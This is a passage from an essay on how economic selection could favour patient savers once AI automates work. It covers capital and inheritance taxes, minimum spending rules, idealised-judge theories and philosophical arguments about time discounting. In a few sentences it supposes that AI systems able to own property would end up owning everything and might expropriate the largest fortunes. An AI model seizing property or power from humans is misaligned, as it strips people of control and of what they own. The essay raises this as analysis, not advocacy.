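Trammell cautioned that even if one robot can become a hundred in a year, the return in money could be modest if the price of robots fell almost as fast as their number grew. He was also less worried than he had been in the essay about ordinary investors being shut out, since private companies still made up well under 20% of the market value of American firms, excluding the smallest.

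Other critics doubt that today's owners would keep their property at all. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that the conclusion follows, but only if several unstated premises hold: people survive, stay in control, remain the main owners of capital, and have their property claims respected without limit. If AI systems could own property, he expects they would end up with all of it. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law in such a world to waving a written claim of ownership at the sea. If AI systems did become the owners, selection could continue among them, and the most patient human investors would have had the advantage only at first.

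### Policies that would stop the process

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a progressive tax on capital. Like the progressive tax in Sarte's model, it could cancel the Hardings' advantage by lowering their return one percentage point more than the Lowes'. The tax would have to take half of a pure accumulator's return to keep the accumulator from outgrowing a temporally neutral agent with a curvature of 2.

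In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel say that a flat tax on consumption, with the proceeds shared equally, would raise money without discouraging saving in the kind of economy they describe. But ownership would still eventually become completely concentrated. Preventing poverty is much easier than stopping selection. Mowshowitz thinks a very small tax could keep everyone in great comfort in a world that rich, and he doesn't mind if other people own galaxies.

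A progressive tax on capital would slow growth, and the capital might leave. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one of them raises its tax, so she puts all new investment in the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much of her capital as the high-tax one after about a decade at a 5% return, or after a year at 100%. Trammell and Patel therefore think the tax needs worldwide coordination, for which they have only a "tenuous hope."

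Albrecht objects that coordination would not be enough, because savers can also avoid the tax by saving less. People would then have less capital to work with, and wages would fall for as long as work still mattered. The objection is weaker for the agents that selection favours most. A pure accumulator needs no particular return to keep saving, so it would reinvest whatever the tax left.

Trammell and Patel also propose taxing large inheritances and adding to small ones. About half of what people leave is money they would have spent had they lived longer, so an inheritance tax should reduce saving by less than a tax on the living would. Mowshowitz replies that the very rich of that era, human or AI, may not die.

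A minimum spending rule would target patience directly. In the earlier comparison of four agents earning 5%, the one with a discount rate of 2% spent 3.5% of its wealth a year. If everyone had to spend at least that much, the neutral agent, the agent with a negative rate and the pure accumulator would all slow to that agent's growth rate of 1.5%. Less patient people would still fall behind. The rule would also have to rise with returns. At a 50% return, even a neutral agent with a curvature of 2 would choose to spend 25% a year. Trammell and Patel describe the rule as in effect a 100% tax on saving above a limit, and admit that some owners would spend on things close to investment, such as research. Mowshowitz expects the rule to cause enormous, perhaps astronomical, waste. Trammell and Patel also suggest a maximum spending rate, so that poorer families don't use up capital they can never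 replace.

The right tax may change as automation advances. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) would rely mainly on taxing consumption once labour income has largely disappeared. If autonomous AI systems later absorbed a growing share of resources, taxing human consumption might no longer raise enough revenue, and governments would have to tax capital instead. Korinek and Lockwood treat taxing such systems as a harvesting problem, like deciding how much timber to cut from a growing forest. The best rate then depends on how much humans discount the future, so human impatience would partly determine how fast the systems' wealth could grow.

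If any of these policies capped inequality, selection might favor fertility instead of patience. Trammell and Patel expect that people with many children would then come to predominate, since large families would no longer leave each child much poorer.

### The conditions for the projections

The projections depend on five conditions in particular. Christiano's estimate is the only number that any of these writers gives.

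| Condition | If it fails | How likely the sources think it is |
|---|---|---|
| Secure property | Savers lose what they have accumulated | Trammell and Patel largely assume it. Mowshowitz thinks it unwise to expect today's claims to survive superintelligence. |
| Faithful transmission of values | Later agents stop saving, or save for something else | Christiano puts the chance of handling the transition to machines above 50% but below 90%. Trammell and Patel expect better ways of binding heirs. |
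| Continued competition | Impatient agents no longer lose ground | Overcoming Bias rejects the idea that anyone can simply overrule competition. Christiano would not be too surprised if obstacles to selection lasted indefinitely. |
| No early lock-in of power | Whoever rules at the time stays in power, patient or not | Crawford finds this reasonable to assume for a while, but gives no probability. |
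| No expropriation | Governments or AI systems take the largest fortunes | Trammell and Patel doubt that countries will coordinate well enough to tax capital heavily. Mowshowitz expects massive redistribution if democratic control survives. |

These conditions partly conflict. To protect a trust for a thousand years, some authority has to outlast every rival, and that is close to a lock-in of power. The same authority could also confiscate the trust at any time, so selection for patience would continue only as long as the authority allowed it.

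## Choosing whose reflection is to judge the change

Suppose the conditions hold, and five centuries from now very patient agents own nearly everything. Whether that is an improvement depends on who judges it. Only people alive today can be asked, which seems to make them the natural judges, but any who discount the future will care little about an outcome that distant.

### The discounting judge

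A Lowe has a discount rate of 2%. With continuous compounding, a benefit 500 years away counts for about 1/22,000 as much to him as the same benefit today. If every year brings the same amount of well-being, everything from year 500 onward is worth about 20 hours of present well-being to him, so that is the most he would give up to decide how the far future goes. A Harding, with a rate of 1%, would give up about eight months' worth.

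The future might be much larger than the present. If it held a billion times as much well-being each year, the Lowe's 20 hours would become more than two million years. But if this larger future began about a thousand years later, it would again be worth only 20 hours.

The Lowe has a preference about what happens after year 500, though he would give up little for it. About 86% of the weight he gives to that period falls in its first century, so he would prefer one splendid century followed by extinction to an endless future that was always 80% as good. A temporally neutral judge would choose the endless future, and very patient agents would probably try to bring it about. The Lowe would count that against them and the neutral judge would count it in their favour, so the verdict depends on the judge's own discount rate.

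Philosophers who distrust people's current preferences usually ask what someone would prefer under better conditions. They disagree about which conditions are better.

### Smith's impartial spectator

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith judges conduct by asking whether an impartial spectator could share the feelings behind it. The spectator doesn't feel other people's present appetites, so a pleasure they will have in a year interests him as much as one they could have now. He finds it absurd to sacrifice the future for the present. He approves of frugality, and even admires it, because he knows how few people manage it.

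This spectator would clearly prefer the Hardings' conduct to the Lowes', but Smith defined him as neutral between present and future pleasures. He lacks the appetite for present pleasure, so he sees no reason to act on it, just as a judge with no sense of smell would see no reason to buy perfume. Smith could reply that the spectator also ignores whose pleasure is at stake, and that this makes him a better judge of quarrels between neighbours. That reply works only if a pleasure's timing matters as little to its value as whose pleasure it is, which people who call discounting irrational have to show.

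Smith put the point more cautiously in a part he added for the 1790 edition, where the spectator sees people's present and future situations as "very nearly the same." The difference hardly matters over the week, the year or the ten years in Smith's examples, but it could over centuries. A discount rate of 0.1% a year takes only 1% off a benefit ten years away, but 39% off one five hundred years away.

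The spectator is more useful for judging the pure accumulator. He approves of giving up a pleasure now for a greater one later, but the accumulator never takes the later one. Smith's prudent man does, gradually relaxing his frugality and enjoying the extra ease as his savings grow. Even the Hardings would get limited praise, because prudence that serves only a person's own health, fortune and rank earns "a certain cold esteem." Smith thinks far more highly of prudence in the service of nobler aims. The spectator would therefore want to know what patient agents were saving for, and he would not admire the patient fanatics in Crawford's model.

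*Rules Within or Without?* (Bréban and Jaffro, 2025) argues that people who take the spectator's view don't become neutral but only act as if they were. Someone who resists a temptation is choosing between two present pleasures, the tempting one and the feeling of deserving approval. Smith also thought that passion distorts most people's idea of what the spectator would say, so they need general rules based on what they have seen others approve and condemn. A society of Hardings could therefore easily arrive at different rules from a society of Lowes.

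### Better-informed versions of living people

A second approach improves the judge's knowledge and leaves his tastes alone as far as possible. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) imagines a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie with complete and vivid knowledge of his body and circumstances, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton, who acknowledges a debt to Richard Brandt's work on rational desire, defines what is good for a person as what this better-informed self would want him to seek. The definition uses what Lonnie-Plus would want for Lonnie rather than what he would want for himself, because Lonnie-Plus has different needs, such as having no use for more information.

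Lowe-Plus would know exactly how each generation of Lowes will live. If the actual Lowe spends freely because he has never pictured his descendants clearly, Lowe-Plus might advise him to save more. But if he spends freely because of pure time preference, he already accepts that their well-being will be as real as his own, and more facts need not change how much weight he gives it. Railton takes rationality to be a matter of choosing good means to one's ends, and he doesn't assume that informed people will share the same ends. Lowe-Plus could recommend spending while Harding-Plus recommends saving, and both would be right about what is good for the person they advise.

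Railton ties a person's good to facts about him at a particular time and sets aside how interests change. His theory therefore covers what is good for each person, but not whether it would be better to replace one kind of person with another. Railton also accepts that some people's informed interests may be repulsive, so full information would not necessarily stop someone from being a fanatic.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a powerful AI should act on what humanity as a whole would wish if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up farther together and "were more the people we wished we were," and only where those wishes agree. Present-biased people often wish they were more patient, so this procedure would probably remove their bias. A Lowe, whose discount rate is steady, has no such wish, so his impatience might well survive.

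Agreement in this proposal depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, not only on how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people can outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wants more agreement for steering humanity towards a narrow outcome than for avoiding one. If people's distant future selves would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody can now understand, that is a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes but a poor reason to fill the world with them. By the same reasoning, a chance that wiser people would value impatience is a reason not to let the last Lowes disappear, but no reason to spend everything now.

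The answer could also depend on when the exercise is carried out. Yudkowsky's method draws on people regardless of their wealth. If selection worked only through wealth, there would still be as many Lowes after five centuries. If it worked through births, most of the people whose wishes the AI extrapolated would be Hardings.

Yudkowsky does not want people to do this to each other. He thinks a friend's disagreement settles the matter once the friend has heard the argument. A Harding therefore couldn't justify taking control of the Lowes' savings by claiming that wiser Lowes would thank her.

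### Why descendants' approval proves little

A Harding born in five hundred years will probably be glad that history went as it did, because she will love her life and the people in it, almost none of whom would have existed otherwise. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman 2009) examines when such gladness supports a choice. It seems to do so when someone is deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film. But a fourteen-year-old who has a baby now will love the child and be glad she had it, and that doesn't mean she should have one now. If she waits, she will be glad of that too, so the same reasoning would support both choices.

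Harman's point holds even though the young mother is right to be glad of her child and has no false beliefs about it. Harman also rejects the reasoning in a case where it looks more persuasive. Someone considering joining the army reserves expects that she would become tougher and more respectful of authority, and would then value being that way, but this expectation does not show that she should join.

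If the Lowes had prevailed, their descendants would have been just as glad, so we cannot use gladness to choose between the two outcomes. Descendants might also be poor witnesses about patience. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, discusses the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses about parenthood because they think of how glad they are that their own children exist. A patient descendant might likewise defend patience because it produced the people she loves.

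People today are in a similar position. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) observes that it is no surprise if people shaped by modern values think those values are better than the old ones.

If the agents that selection produces are the ones who judge the change, their approval could be almost certain. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson predicts that after enough evolution, descendants will know that what they value is having more descendants. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows. Such agents would judge the change by a standard that the winners automatically meet, as a pure accumulator would if it judged the change by how rich it had become. Hanson adds that people who don't compete to have more descendants are putting less weight on the future, but a person can care very much how the future goes without wanting it to contain more people like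 herself.

Descendants' complaints would be stronger evidence than their approval. Suppose 99% of them would approve of the change if it was good and 95% if it was bad. Hearing one of them approve would raise the odds that it was good by about 4%, while hearing one disapprove would cut those odds to a fifth of what they were.

### When idealised judges disagree

Idealised versions of the same person might also disagree with each other. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines a novel that turns its readers into egoists without using falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist who learns that it would convert him too might call the conversion brainwashing, but would call it an insight after reading the book. If only the judgement of an idealised self makes values correct, someone still has to decide whether that self has read the book.

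The order of events during reflection can matter as much as their content. Suppose one version of a Lowe begins by reading letters from his family in year 500, until he thinks of the writers as close relatives. Another first relives the best days of the family's comfortable early decades and reads the letters later. Both end with the same information, but the first might now have a discount rate near zero, while the second might keep his old rate of 2% and feel that the first has become rather morbid.

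Requiring an idealised self to approve of the process that produced it would not help, since both Lowes would approve. Carlsmith calls this test "too cheap." A process that brainwashed someone into wanting only paperclips could also make him grateful for the brainwashing.

Time preference is especially awkward for these theories because ideal reflection usually includes calm and plenty of time. Carlsmith asks why a cool hour should count for more than a hot one. People are less drawn to the present in a cool hour, so choosing that condition already favours patience. Someone who deliberates for a thousand years before acting is also already patient, whereas a Lowe would probably want to stop sooner.

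Full information raises another difficulty. No human brain could hold it, so Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain. Its favourite world consists of light bouncing between tiny machines, for reasons it cannot explain to him. He is unsure whether to trust its preference over his own preference for a world of happy puppies.

Forethought doubts that reflection would lead most people to the same values, though it might still lead different people to similar ones. People have done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may move much further apart as they do more, just as two walkers who leave the same spot in different directions are still close after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. People would also have to settle how much to trust their intuitions, how much to value simple theories, and how far they are willing to move from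 their starting views. If no moral facts exist independently of what people value, nothing obliges them to settle these questions in the same way. If such facts do exist, people are more likely to arrive at the same beliefs, but they may not want to act on them.

Forethought is somewhat more hopeful about time preference itself. It suggests that reflection with the help of superintelligent AI might make people much more likely to adopt views that do not discount the future. Such a change would be evidence for patience, unlike a change produced by selection. But people could still disagree about what the future should contain, like the long-termists and fanatics in Crawford's model. The essay also allows that discounting might be right.

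Idealised selves may agree on some things and disagree on much else. Hardly any of Carlsmith's plausible idealised selves would want him to spend his life eating bricks, so he can be fairly sure that this would be a mistake. Most idealised Hardings and Lowes would probably reject a future full of pure accumulators that nobody ever benefits from, and welcome the end of present bias. They would be much less likely to agree on whether a steady rate of 2% is worse than 1%, or 1% worse than zero, so the verdict on that question depends on which idealised self one chooses to trust. Carlsmith accepts this, and treats his idealised selves as advisers who leave the choice to him.

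### Whether consent settles the matter

If judges cannot agree on the result, they might still agree on whether it came about fairly. Patient people could gain control of the future through trades that leave everyone better off at the time. Suppose one agent has a discount factor of 0.96 and another 0.99. The table shows what a claim to one unit of future benefit is worth to each now.

| Delay | Least the impatient agent would accept | Most the patient agent would pay |
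|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| 100 years | 0.017 | 0.37 |
| 500 years | 0.0000000014 | 0.0066 |

If the patient agent buys the 100-year claim for 0.1 units, the impatient agent gains about 0.08 by his valuation and the patient agent gains about 0.27 by hers. The impatient agent would sell the 500-year claim for almost nothing. Forethought notes that trade might give patient agents control of the future much faster than saving would. The patient saver who started with 1% of the wealth needed over two centuries to catch up, but she could buy claims to the distant future in a day if anyone sold them.

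Forethought sees trade between groups with different values as the most likely route to a very good future, and lists different rates of pure time preference among the reasons to trade. Impatient people could have more now in exchange for letting patient people decide what happens later. If selection eliminated the impatient, this trade would be impossible. Forethought also warns that threats could ruin such bargaining, and that the outcome depends on how power is distributed when the bargaining takes place. Lowes would have much more to offer in the first century than in the fifth.

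If both sides understand the trade and neither is under pressure, their consent does much to justify it between them at the time. It is less clear that their consent justifies anything to the seller's later self. If he is still alive in a hundred years, as a copied mind might be, he will lack a unit of benefit that he sold for a tenth of a unit. He can't blame weakness of will, because he discounts steadily and would make the same kind of sale again. But he can complain that his earlier self gave his interests less than 2% of the weight he gives them now.

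Philosophers disagree about whether that complaint should have counted on the day of the sale. Subjectivists hold that a person's reasons come from his desires, and some think only his current desires are fundamental. Parfit objected that this gives future reasons too little authority. Shemmer partly agrees in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, holding that future reasons sometimes have authority in present decisions. Even so, a later complaint would not prove that the sale was wrong, because a complaint, like the gladness in Harman's examples, can be reasonable afterwards without showing what the person should have done.

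Heirs are harder to bind, because they never agreed to anything. One could argue that parents don't owe their children a fortune, so Lowe takes nothing that belongs to his heirs if he spends his savings. That argument doesn't apply if he pledges his great-grandchildren's wages or permanently sells their share of political power, because neither is his to give away.

The trades also affect people who take no part in them. Suppose every Lowe voluntarily sells his claims on the future to trusts that reinvest everything. Each sale leaves the seller better off in his own judgment, but together the sales could produce the world of pure accumulators that most idealised Hardings and Lowes would reject. A good result also wouldn't justify every way of reaching it. If a government took the Lowes' savings and gave them to the Hardings, wealth-weighted average patience would rise much faster than through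 selection, but the Lowes would still have a grievance, even if their great-grandchildren were glad of the result.

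## Testing the claim that patience corrects a mistake

The Lowes' grievance would be weaker if their discounting were an error. Few people regret it when the market ruins an investor who thinks a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time. If a 2% discount rate is that kind of error, selection for patience replaces worse judgement with better. Economists and philosophers have given several reasons to think it is, but these reasons apply to different kinds of impatience, and some imply that the Hardings are mistaken too.

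### Whether a date can be a reason

In 1871 the economist William Stanley Jevons described how to divide a good, such as a cake, over several days. For each day, a person multiplies the pleasure of another slice by the chance of getting to eat it, and then by a third number for how strongly they feel that day's pleasure in advance. The division is best when the result is the same for every day. According to Callender's *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, Jevons thought that only the first two numbers belonged in the calculation, and that a person of perfect good sense would set the third at one.

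Many others agreed that it is a mistake to care less about something only because it comes later. Henry Sidgwick wrote in 1874 that his feelings next year should matter to him as much as his feelings in the next minute, if he could be equally sure of them. Arthur Pigou blamed discounting on a faulty "telescopic faculty", and Ramsey blamed it on weak imagination. John Rawls held in 1971 that whether something comes earlier or later is not a rational reason to care more or less about it.

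Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, tests this view on a man called Garfield, who hates having pain on Mondays. Garfield would rather have an operation without anaesthetic next Tuesday than with anaesthetic next Monday, although pain feels the same to him on both days. The usual explanation of what is wrong with him also counts against discounting:

1. A rational person's preferences do not depend on arbitrary differences, meaning differences that give no reason to prefer one thing to another.
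2. Whether an experience comes sooner or later is an arbitrary difference.
3. So a rational person does not prefer an experience merely because it comes sooner.

Philosophers dispute both premises. Followers of David Hume deny that basic preferences need reasons, and criticise them only if they rest on false beliefs or conflict with one another. Others accept that there are reasons for preferences but think people may also prefer things without a reason. For example, someone who can see the same opera this month or next may just pick this month. The second premise fails if getting what one wants is itself part of a good life. If Lowe wanted his pleasures early, he would then have a reason to prefer them early.

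All these replies excuse Garfield as well as the Lowes. Podgorski leaves readers to decide whether that discredits the replies or shows that Garfield is less irrational than he looks. Most people will find Garfield hard to defend but probably won't find a mild preference for earlier pleasures nearly as strange.

Callender doubts that anyone can isolate a preference about time alone. People age, their tastes change and they die, and the laws of nature may tie such changes to the passage of time. To find a person's "pure" time preference, we would have to imagine her without these changes, as someone so unlike real people that her preferences would be a poor guide to theirs. Callender compares time with space. People care how far they live from a rubbish dump because of the smells and traffic, and nobody tries to measure their pure spatial discount rate.

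The comparison with space may help the other side more. After accounting for the smells and the traffic, few of us think a headache matters less because it happens fifty miles away. Greene, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, accepts much of Callender's criticism of using steady discounting as the standard, but argues that the right standard is no discounting. Callender's objection would also be weaker for copied minds that did not age, because they would resemble the person he finds too remote to matter.

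As Callender notes, steady discounting also implies that events count for more the longer ago they happened, if the same rate applies to the past and the future. At 2% a year, a headache five centuries ago would matter about 20,000 times as much as one today, which is not how anyone feels. A discounter can apply her rate only to the future, but she then has to explain why it stops at the present.

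### Caring less about a more distant self

Parfit offered a reason for discounting that does not depend on dates. He thought people have special reason to care about their own future partly because of direct psychological links, such as memories, intentions and lasting traits of character. These links usually weaken over the decades, so a person may rationally care less about herself in old age than about herself next year.

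Jeff McMahan supports this idea with the case of a twenty-year-old who has a disease that will kill her within five years. A treatment would give her about sixty happy years, but it would erase her memories and completely change her personality. McMahan expects most people to doubt that she should take it. Podgorski suspects that most would take it, and thinks that those who refused might just want to finish their present projects. He also describes a man who needs a painful operation and must spend a day under a pill that temporarily removes his memories and personality. The operation would take two hours if he had it while under the pill, and one hour otherwise. If pain counted for much less when psychological links were weak, the man might do well to choose the longer operation, but that choice seems clearly wrong.

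Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, objects that Parfit's reason supports the wrong pattern of discounting. Suppose half of a woman's links fade at 10% a year and the other half at 1%. She loses 5.5% of them in the first year, but in the thirty-first she loses only about 1.5% of those that remain, because nearly all of them are the slow-fading kind. So her discount rate is lower for more distant years. If she discounts in this way at every age, she will sometimes reverse her own plans, just as a present-biased person does.

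Parfit's reason cannot support the Lowes' discount rate over five centuries, because a Lowe shares no memories or intentions with descendants he will never meet. It matters more for agents that live a very long time. A mind that copied itself without losing anything would have little reason of this kind to discount, and less than a person who changes a great deal. Selection for reliable copying would then produce agents whose patience suits them, but this would not show that the people they replaced had been mistaken about their own lives.

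Another defence of discounting, in Dorsey's *Should We Delay Gratification?*, compares it to parental partiality. Parents may favour their own children over strangers, and a person might likewise favour the future selves to whom she feels closest, usually the nearest ones. Dorsey also rejects the popular argument for patience that people who make sacrifices now are compensated later. The dispute is over whether a later benefit of the same size is full compensation. Dorsey nevertheless accepts temporal neutrality and admits that it is difficult to argue for.

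Podgorski replies that people usually justify favouring friends and family by pointing to gratitude, promises or shared experiences. None of these distinguishes a woman's self next year from her self in thirty years. Her greater affection for the nearer self can't justify itself either. If it could, someone who favoured green-eyed people could justify that just by saying that he favours them. The dispute remains open, and Yu (2025) partly defends favouring the near future in *Time Biases and Rationality*.

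### Plans that people reverse

It is much easier to show that present bias is a mistake, because the person who has it can often see the damage herself. In Ahmed's example, Alice expects on Monday to have 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. She gives up 20 of Wednesday's units for 30 more on Thursday. By Tuesday, Wednesday is close enough to tempt her, so she gives up 40 of Thursday's units for 10 more on Wednesday. She ends up with 50 units on each day, 10 fewer than if she had refused both trades, so she must prefer refusing both, however impatient she is.

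Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that only steady discounting reliably prevents this, provided that a person discounts in the same way at every date. Some philosophers still deny that Alice is irrational, since she never controls both decisions at once and people's preferences often change without anyone calling them irrational. But whether or not we call her irrational, she loses 10 units on each day for nothing, so removing present bias would help her on her own terms.

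Such a change may be smaller than the usual experiments suggest. Experimenters usually ask about near and distant rewards on the same day, as in the earlier choices between $100 and $110. Callender points out that someone who is impatient only about the near rewards has not yet changed her mind. To find out whether she will, researchers have to ask her again when the distant rewards are close. In a study in rural Nigeria that questioned people twice, 43% changed their preferences, but only about half of those had also shown the uneven discounting that usually counts as evidence of present bias. Changes of mind without uneven discounting were linked to a shortage of money after an unexpected loss of income, and long-run selection for patience would be a poor remedy for that.

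The argument from broken plans does not apply to the Lowes, who keep to their plans. Someone with a steady discount rate of 50% would be just as consistent, and Callender notes that such a person might follow her plan to ruin. Steady discounters can even have regrets. A man who spends his fortune in one weekend may regret it on Monday, when the fun is over and he still has bills to pay. But that regret is not a general argument against a family whose spending rises by 1% a year.

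### Where impatience comes from

If Rogers is right, natural selection produced a discount rate of about 2% because a child carries only half of a parent's genes. That looks like a poor reason for a Lowe to care less about his great-grandchildren's happiness. Selection would have made him impatient whether or not impatience was justified, so his feeling that earlier benefits matter more is no evidence that they do.

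The same argument applies to patience produced by competition. Those who spend less accumulate more, whether or not later benefits matter as much as earlier ones. A Harding five centuries from now who finds neutrality obvious should therefore trust that feeling no more than a Lowe should trust his. Selection also rewards negative discount rates and pure accumulators more than it rewards neutrality. The argument from origins removes some support from both sides without changing how they compare.

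A defender of neutrality could answer that Sidgwick reached it by reasoning, not by inheriting a tendency to save. That gives neutrality independent support, but the support comes from the argument about arbitrary differences, which other people have rejected after reasoning of their own.

The evolutionary explanation is also uncertain. Callender asks whether our ancestors faced many clear choices between a small reward soon and a larger one later. But if the explanation is right, it helps to identify one genuine mistake, which is counting the same risk twice. Suppose a person has an inherited discount rate of 2% a year that evolved because 2% of people died each year. She works out that she has a 49% chance of living to enjoy a benefit 35 years away. If she also applies her inherited discount, she gives the benefit only 24% of its full weight. She can correct this without deciding whether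 pure time preference is irrational, because she never meant to allow for death twice.

### When impatience is poor foresight

Some people may look impatient only because they cannot see the future clearly. In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson (2017) model agents with no pure time preference. An agent estimates the value of a future reward by imagining it, with a random error that tends to grow with the delay. A sensible agent therefore adjusts its estimate towards the average value of rewards of that kind.

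If the variance of the error grows in proportion to the delay, t, the imagined value receives the weight

1 ÷ (1 + αt),

where α compares the error added by each year of delay with how much rewards of that kind normally vary. Suppose the average reward is worth nothing and α is 0.1. The agent will then, on average, estimate a reward ten years away at half its true value and one thirty years away at a quarter. An observer would see a discount rate that starts at 10% a year and falls as the delay grows, although the agent cares about every year equally.

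Poor forecasters, like present-biased people, can reverse their plans, but they would respond differently to help. A present-biased saver may welcome an account that she cannot withdraw from until she retires. A poor forecaster sees no need for one, but she changes her plans when someone shows her what retirement will be like. A Lowe who foresees everything and still discounts at 2% wants neither the locked account nor the information.

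Gabaix and Laibson cite some evidence that foresight matters. Monkeys facing an abstract choice on a computer seem to discount rewards by 10% a second, but they discount very little when the task resembles looking for food. Telling older American workers about the benefits of claiming their public pensions later reduced early retirement by four percentage points. Neither result shows how much of people's impatience is poor foresight, and Gabaix and Laibson accept that poor foresight is hard to distinguish from true time preference.

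If most impatient people are poor forecasters, replacing them with better forecasters would make society look more patient without changing its values. Most people would welcome decisions that served their existing aims better. But training and better information could bring the same improvement without anyone losing a fortune, and selection would be a slow and wasteful way to get it.

Better foresight might also do little to improve decisions about the very distant future. Nobody can reliably imagine life in the year 2500, so even a perfectly patient person should pay limited attention to her vague picture of it. That would be a sensible response to ignorance, and forcing her to act more patiently would not make her less ignorant.

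### Discounting other people's lives

Most of the arguments so far concern one person's present and future. The Lowes' discount rate is harder to defend when it applies to their descendants. Cowen argues in *Caring about the Distant Future* that wanting a steak dinner sooner may or may not be rational, but it cannot justify giving less weight to people who do not yet exist. Our great-great-grandchildren do not experience a wait before they are born, and medieval peasants did not benefit from being born before us.

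Cowen and Parfit had earlier asked readers to imagine learning at twenty-one that they would soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted more dessert. Discounting could justify her choice. Even at the Hardings' rate of 1%, a death today would have counted for less than one 700-millionth of a death in Cleopatra's time. The argument therefore counts against the Hardings' discounting too, though they would have less to correct than the Lowes.

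Cowen also points out that astronauts travelling at nearly the speed of light could return to Earth millions of years from now, after a trip that may last only a few years for them. If welfare in the distant future counts for almost nothing, we would have little reason to give them enough fuel to land safely, even though they are alive today.

Partiality may be a better defence than time preference here too. Greene (2024) argues in *Social bias, not time bias* that people who care less about future generations do so because those generations are socially distant from them. Impatience seems to be about waiting. For example, someone who can have one cookie now or two in ten hours will hardly mind the delay if she will be unconscious throughout it. Unborn people do not wait, so impatience does not apply to their case, but partiality could, because they are strangers to us.

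Even so, partiality does not support a steady discount rate. It may explain why a Lowe cares more about his grandchildren than about people in the year 2500. But a rate of 2% also implies that he should care seven times as much about people in 2500 as about people in 2600, and partiality can't explain that, because both groups are strangers to him.

So the case against discounting is much stronger across lives than within one. That does not mean the Lowes wronged anybody by saving less than the Hardings. Failing to make rich heirs richer is very different from causing someone's death for a dessert, and a person can reject discounting without thinking she owes her descendants the largest possible inheritance.

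### Why people do not invest for the far future

*For Discount Rates*, Hanson's 2008 post on Overcoming Bias, defends discounting in reply to a post by Yudkowsky against it. It begins with a billionaire who builds an asteroid shield that at first protects every place equally. Rich cities offer to pay for more protection, while poor and thinly populated regions would rather have less protection and some cash. If the billionaire agrees to both requests, everyone gains, but the protection is no longer equal.

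Hanson applies the same reasoning to different times. If people in the future would rather receive money than protection from some disaster, the best way to help them is to invest for them. Suppose a project costs $1 million and gives people a century from now benefits worth $19 million, a return of about 3% a year. Investing the $1 million at 5% instead would give them $131 million. The investment would therefore help them more than the project, even though future people matter just as much as present ones.

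A temporally neutral person can accept all of this, because she can use the market rate to decide how to help the future without treating it as a measure of how much the future matters. Hanson's next point is more uncomfortable for her. A dollar invested at 2% for 12,000 years would be worth a googol dollars (a one followed by a hundred zeros), even after allowing for a 99.9% chance that nobody receives it. People who cared even slightly about the far future should be eager to make such investments, but almost nobody does, so Hanson concludes that almost nobody cares. He suspects that people want to control the future rather than enrich it.

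There are other explanations. A googol is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so growth at 2% could not continue for that long. A fund would also face the obstacles that have kept old churches and foundations from growing so rich. Someone who worried about human extinction might sensibly spend the money on preventing it instead, since a fund would benefit no one if humanity died out.

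Market returns are also a poor measure of what the future is worth, because future people cannot take part in today's markets. Cowen describes a thought experiment by the philosopher John Broome in which a trust borrows against future people's earnings and bids on their behalf for or against current policies. Future people would presumably get a better deal than they do now, but it is hard to estimate how much the trust could bid for them without first choosing a discount rate.

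Suppose Hanson is nevertheless right that hardly anyone cares about the far future. Then selection for patience would replace people with agents who do care about it, rather than help people act on a concern they already have. The change would be an improvement only if people ought to have cared.

### How much a neutral person would have to save

Temporal neutrality can require a great deal of saving, as Ramsey noticed in the same 1928 paper in which he called discounting indefensible. By his rule, a family should save the amount that, multiplied by the value of an extra pound of spending, equals the gap between its present satisfaction and bliss. He illustrated this with a family that has £500 a year. If it spends £200, its satisfaction is 3 on a scale where bliss is 8, and an extra pound of spending is worth about one sixtieth of a unit. Since 300 × 1/60 is 5, which equals the gap, the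 family should save £300, or 60% of its income. Ramsey admitted that this was much more than anyone would normally recommend.

The growth rule gives similar figures. A temporally neutral saver with a fixed return saves 1/γ of what her wealth earns, where γ is the curvature. That is half when γ is 2 and two thirds when γ is 1.5. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that morality could not demand this much saving of any generation, and concluded that people may give themselves some extra weight.

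*Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* raises the same objection about very large future populations. If the future contains vastly more people than the present, tiny benefits to each of them could outweigh terrible losses to everyone alive, and present people would become slaves to the future. Christian Tarsney answers that helping the world's poor may also demand too much of us, but nobody concludes from this that suffering matters less when it is far away. Mintz-Woo replies that the future's demands would be far larger, because rich countries could end extreme poverty at a modest cost if they cooperated.

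Mintz-Woo is probably right about the size, but Tarsney's point still stands. A limit on what people must sacrifice does not have to reduce the value of the benefits they could provide. We could say that a generation may keep a fair share for itself and that later generations matter just as much. This would justify the Lowes' spending but not their discount rate.

### Equal treatment of endless generations

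Another difficulty appears if the future never ends. Suppose we describe a possible future by listing the well-being of each generation. Three conditions for ranking such lists seem reasonable:

- **Equal treatment:** exchanging the fortunes of two generations makes a future neither better nor worse.
- **Sensitivity:** a future is better if one generation gains and none loses.
- **Continuity:** if a series of equally good futures comes ever closer to some final future, that final future is equally good too.

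Suppose the first generation has one unit of well-being and every other generation has none. Equal treatment implies that it would be just as good if the second generation had the unit instead, or the third, or the millionth. If we keep moving the unit later, each generation eventually has none, so the series approaches a future in which nobody ever gets it. One natural version of continuity implies that this future is as good as the original, but sensitivity implies that it is worse, so the three conditions contradict one another.

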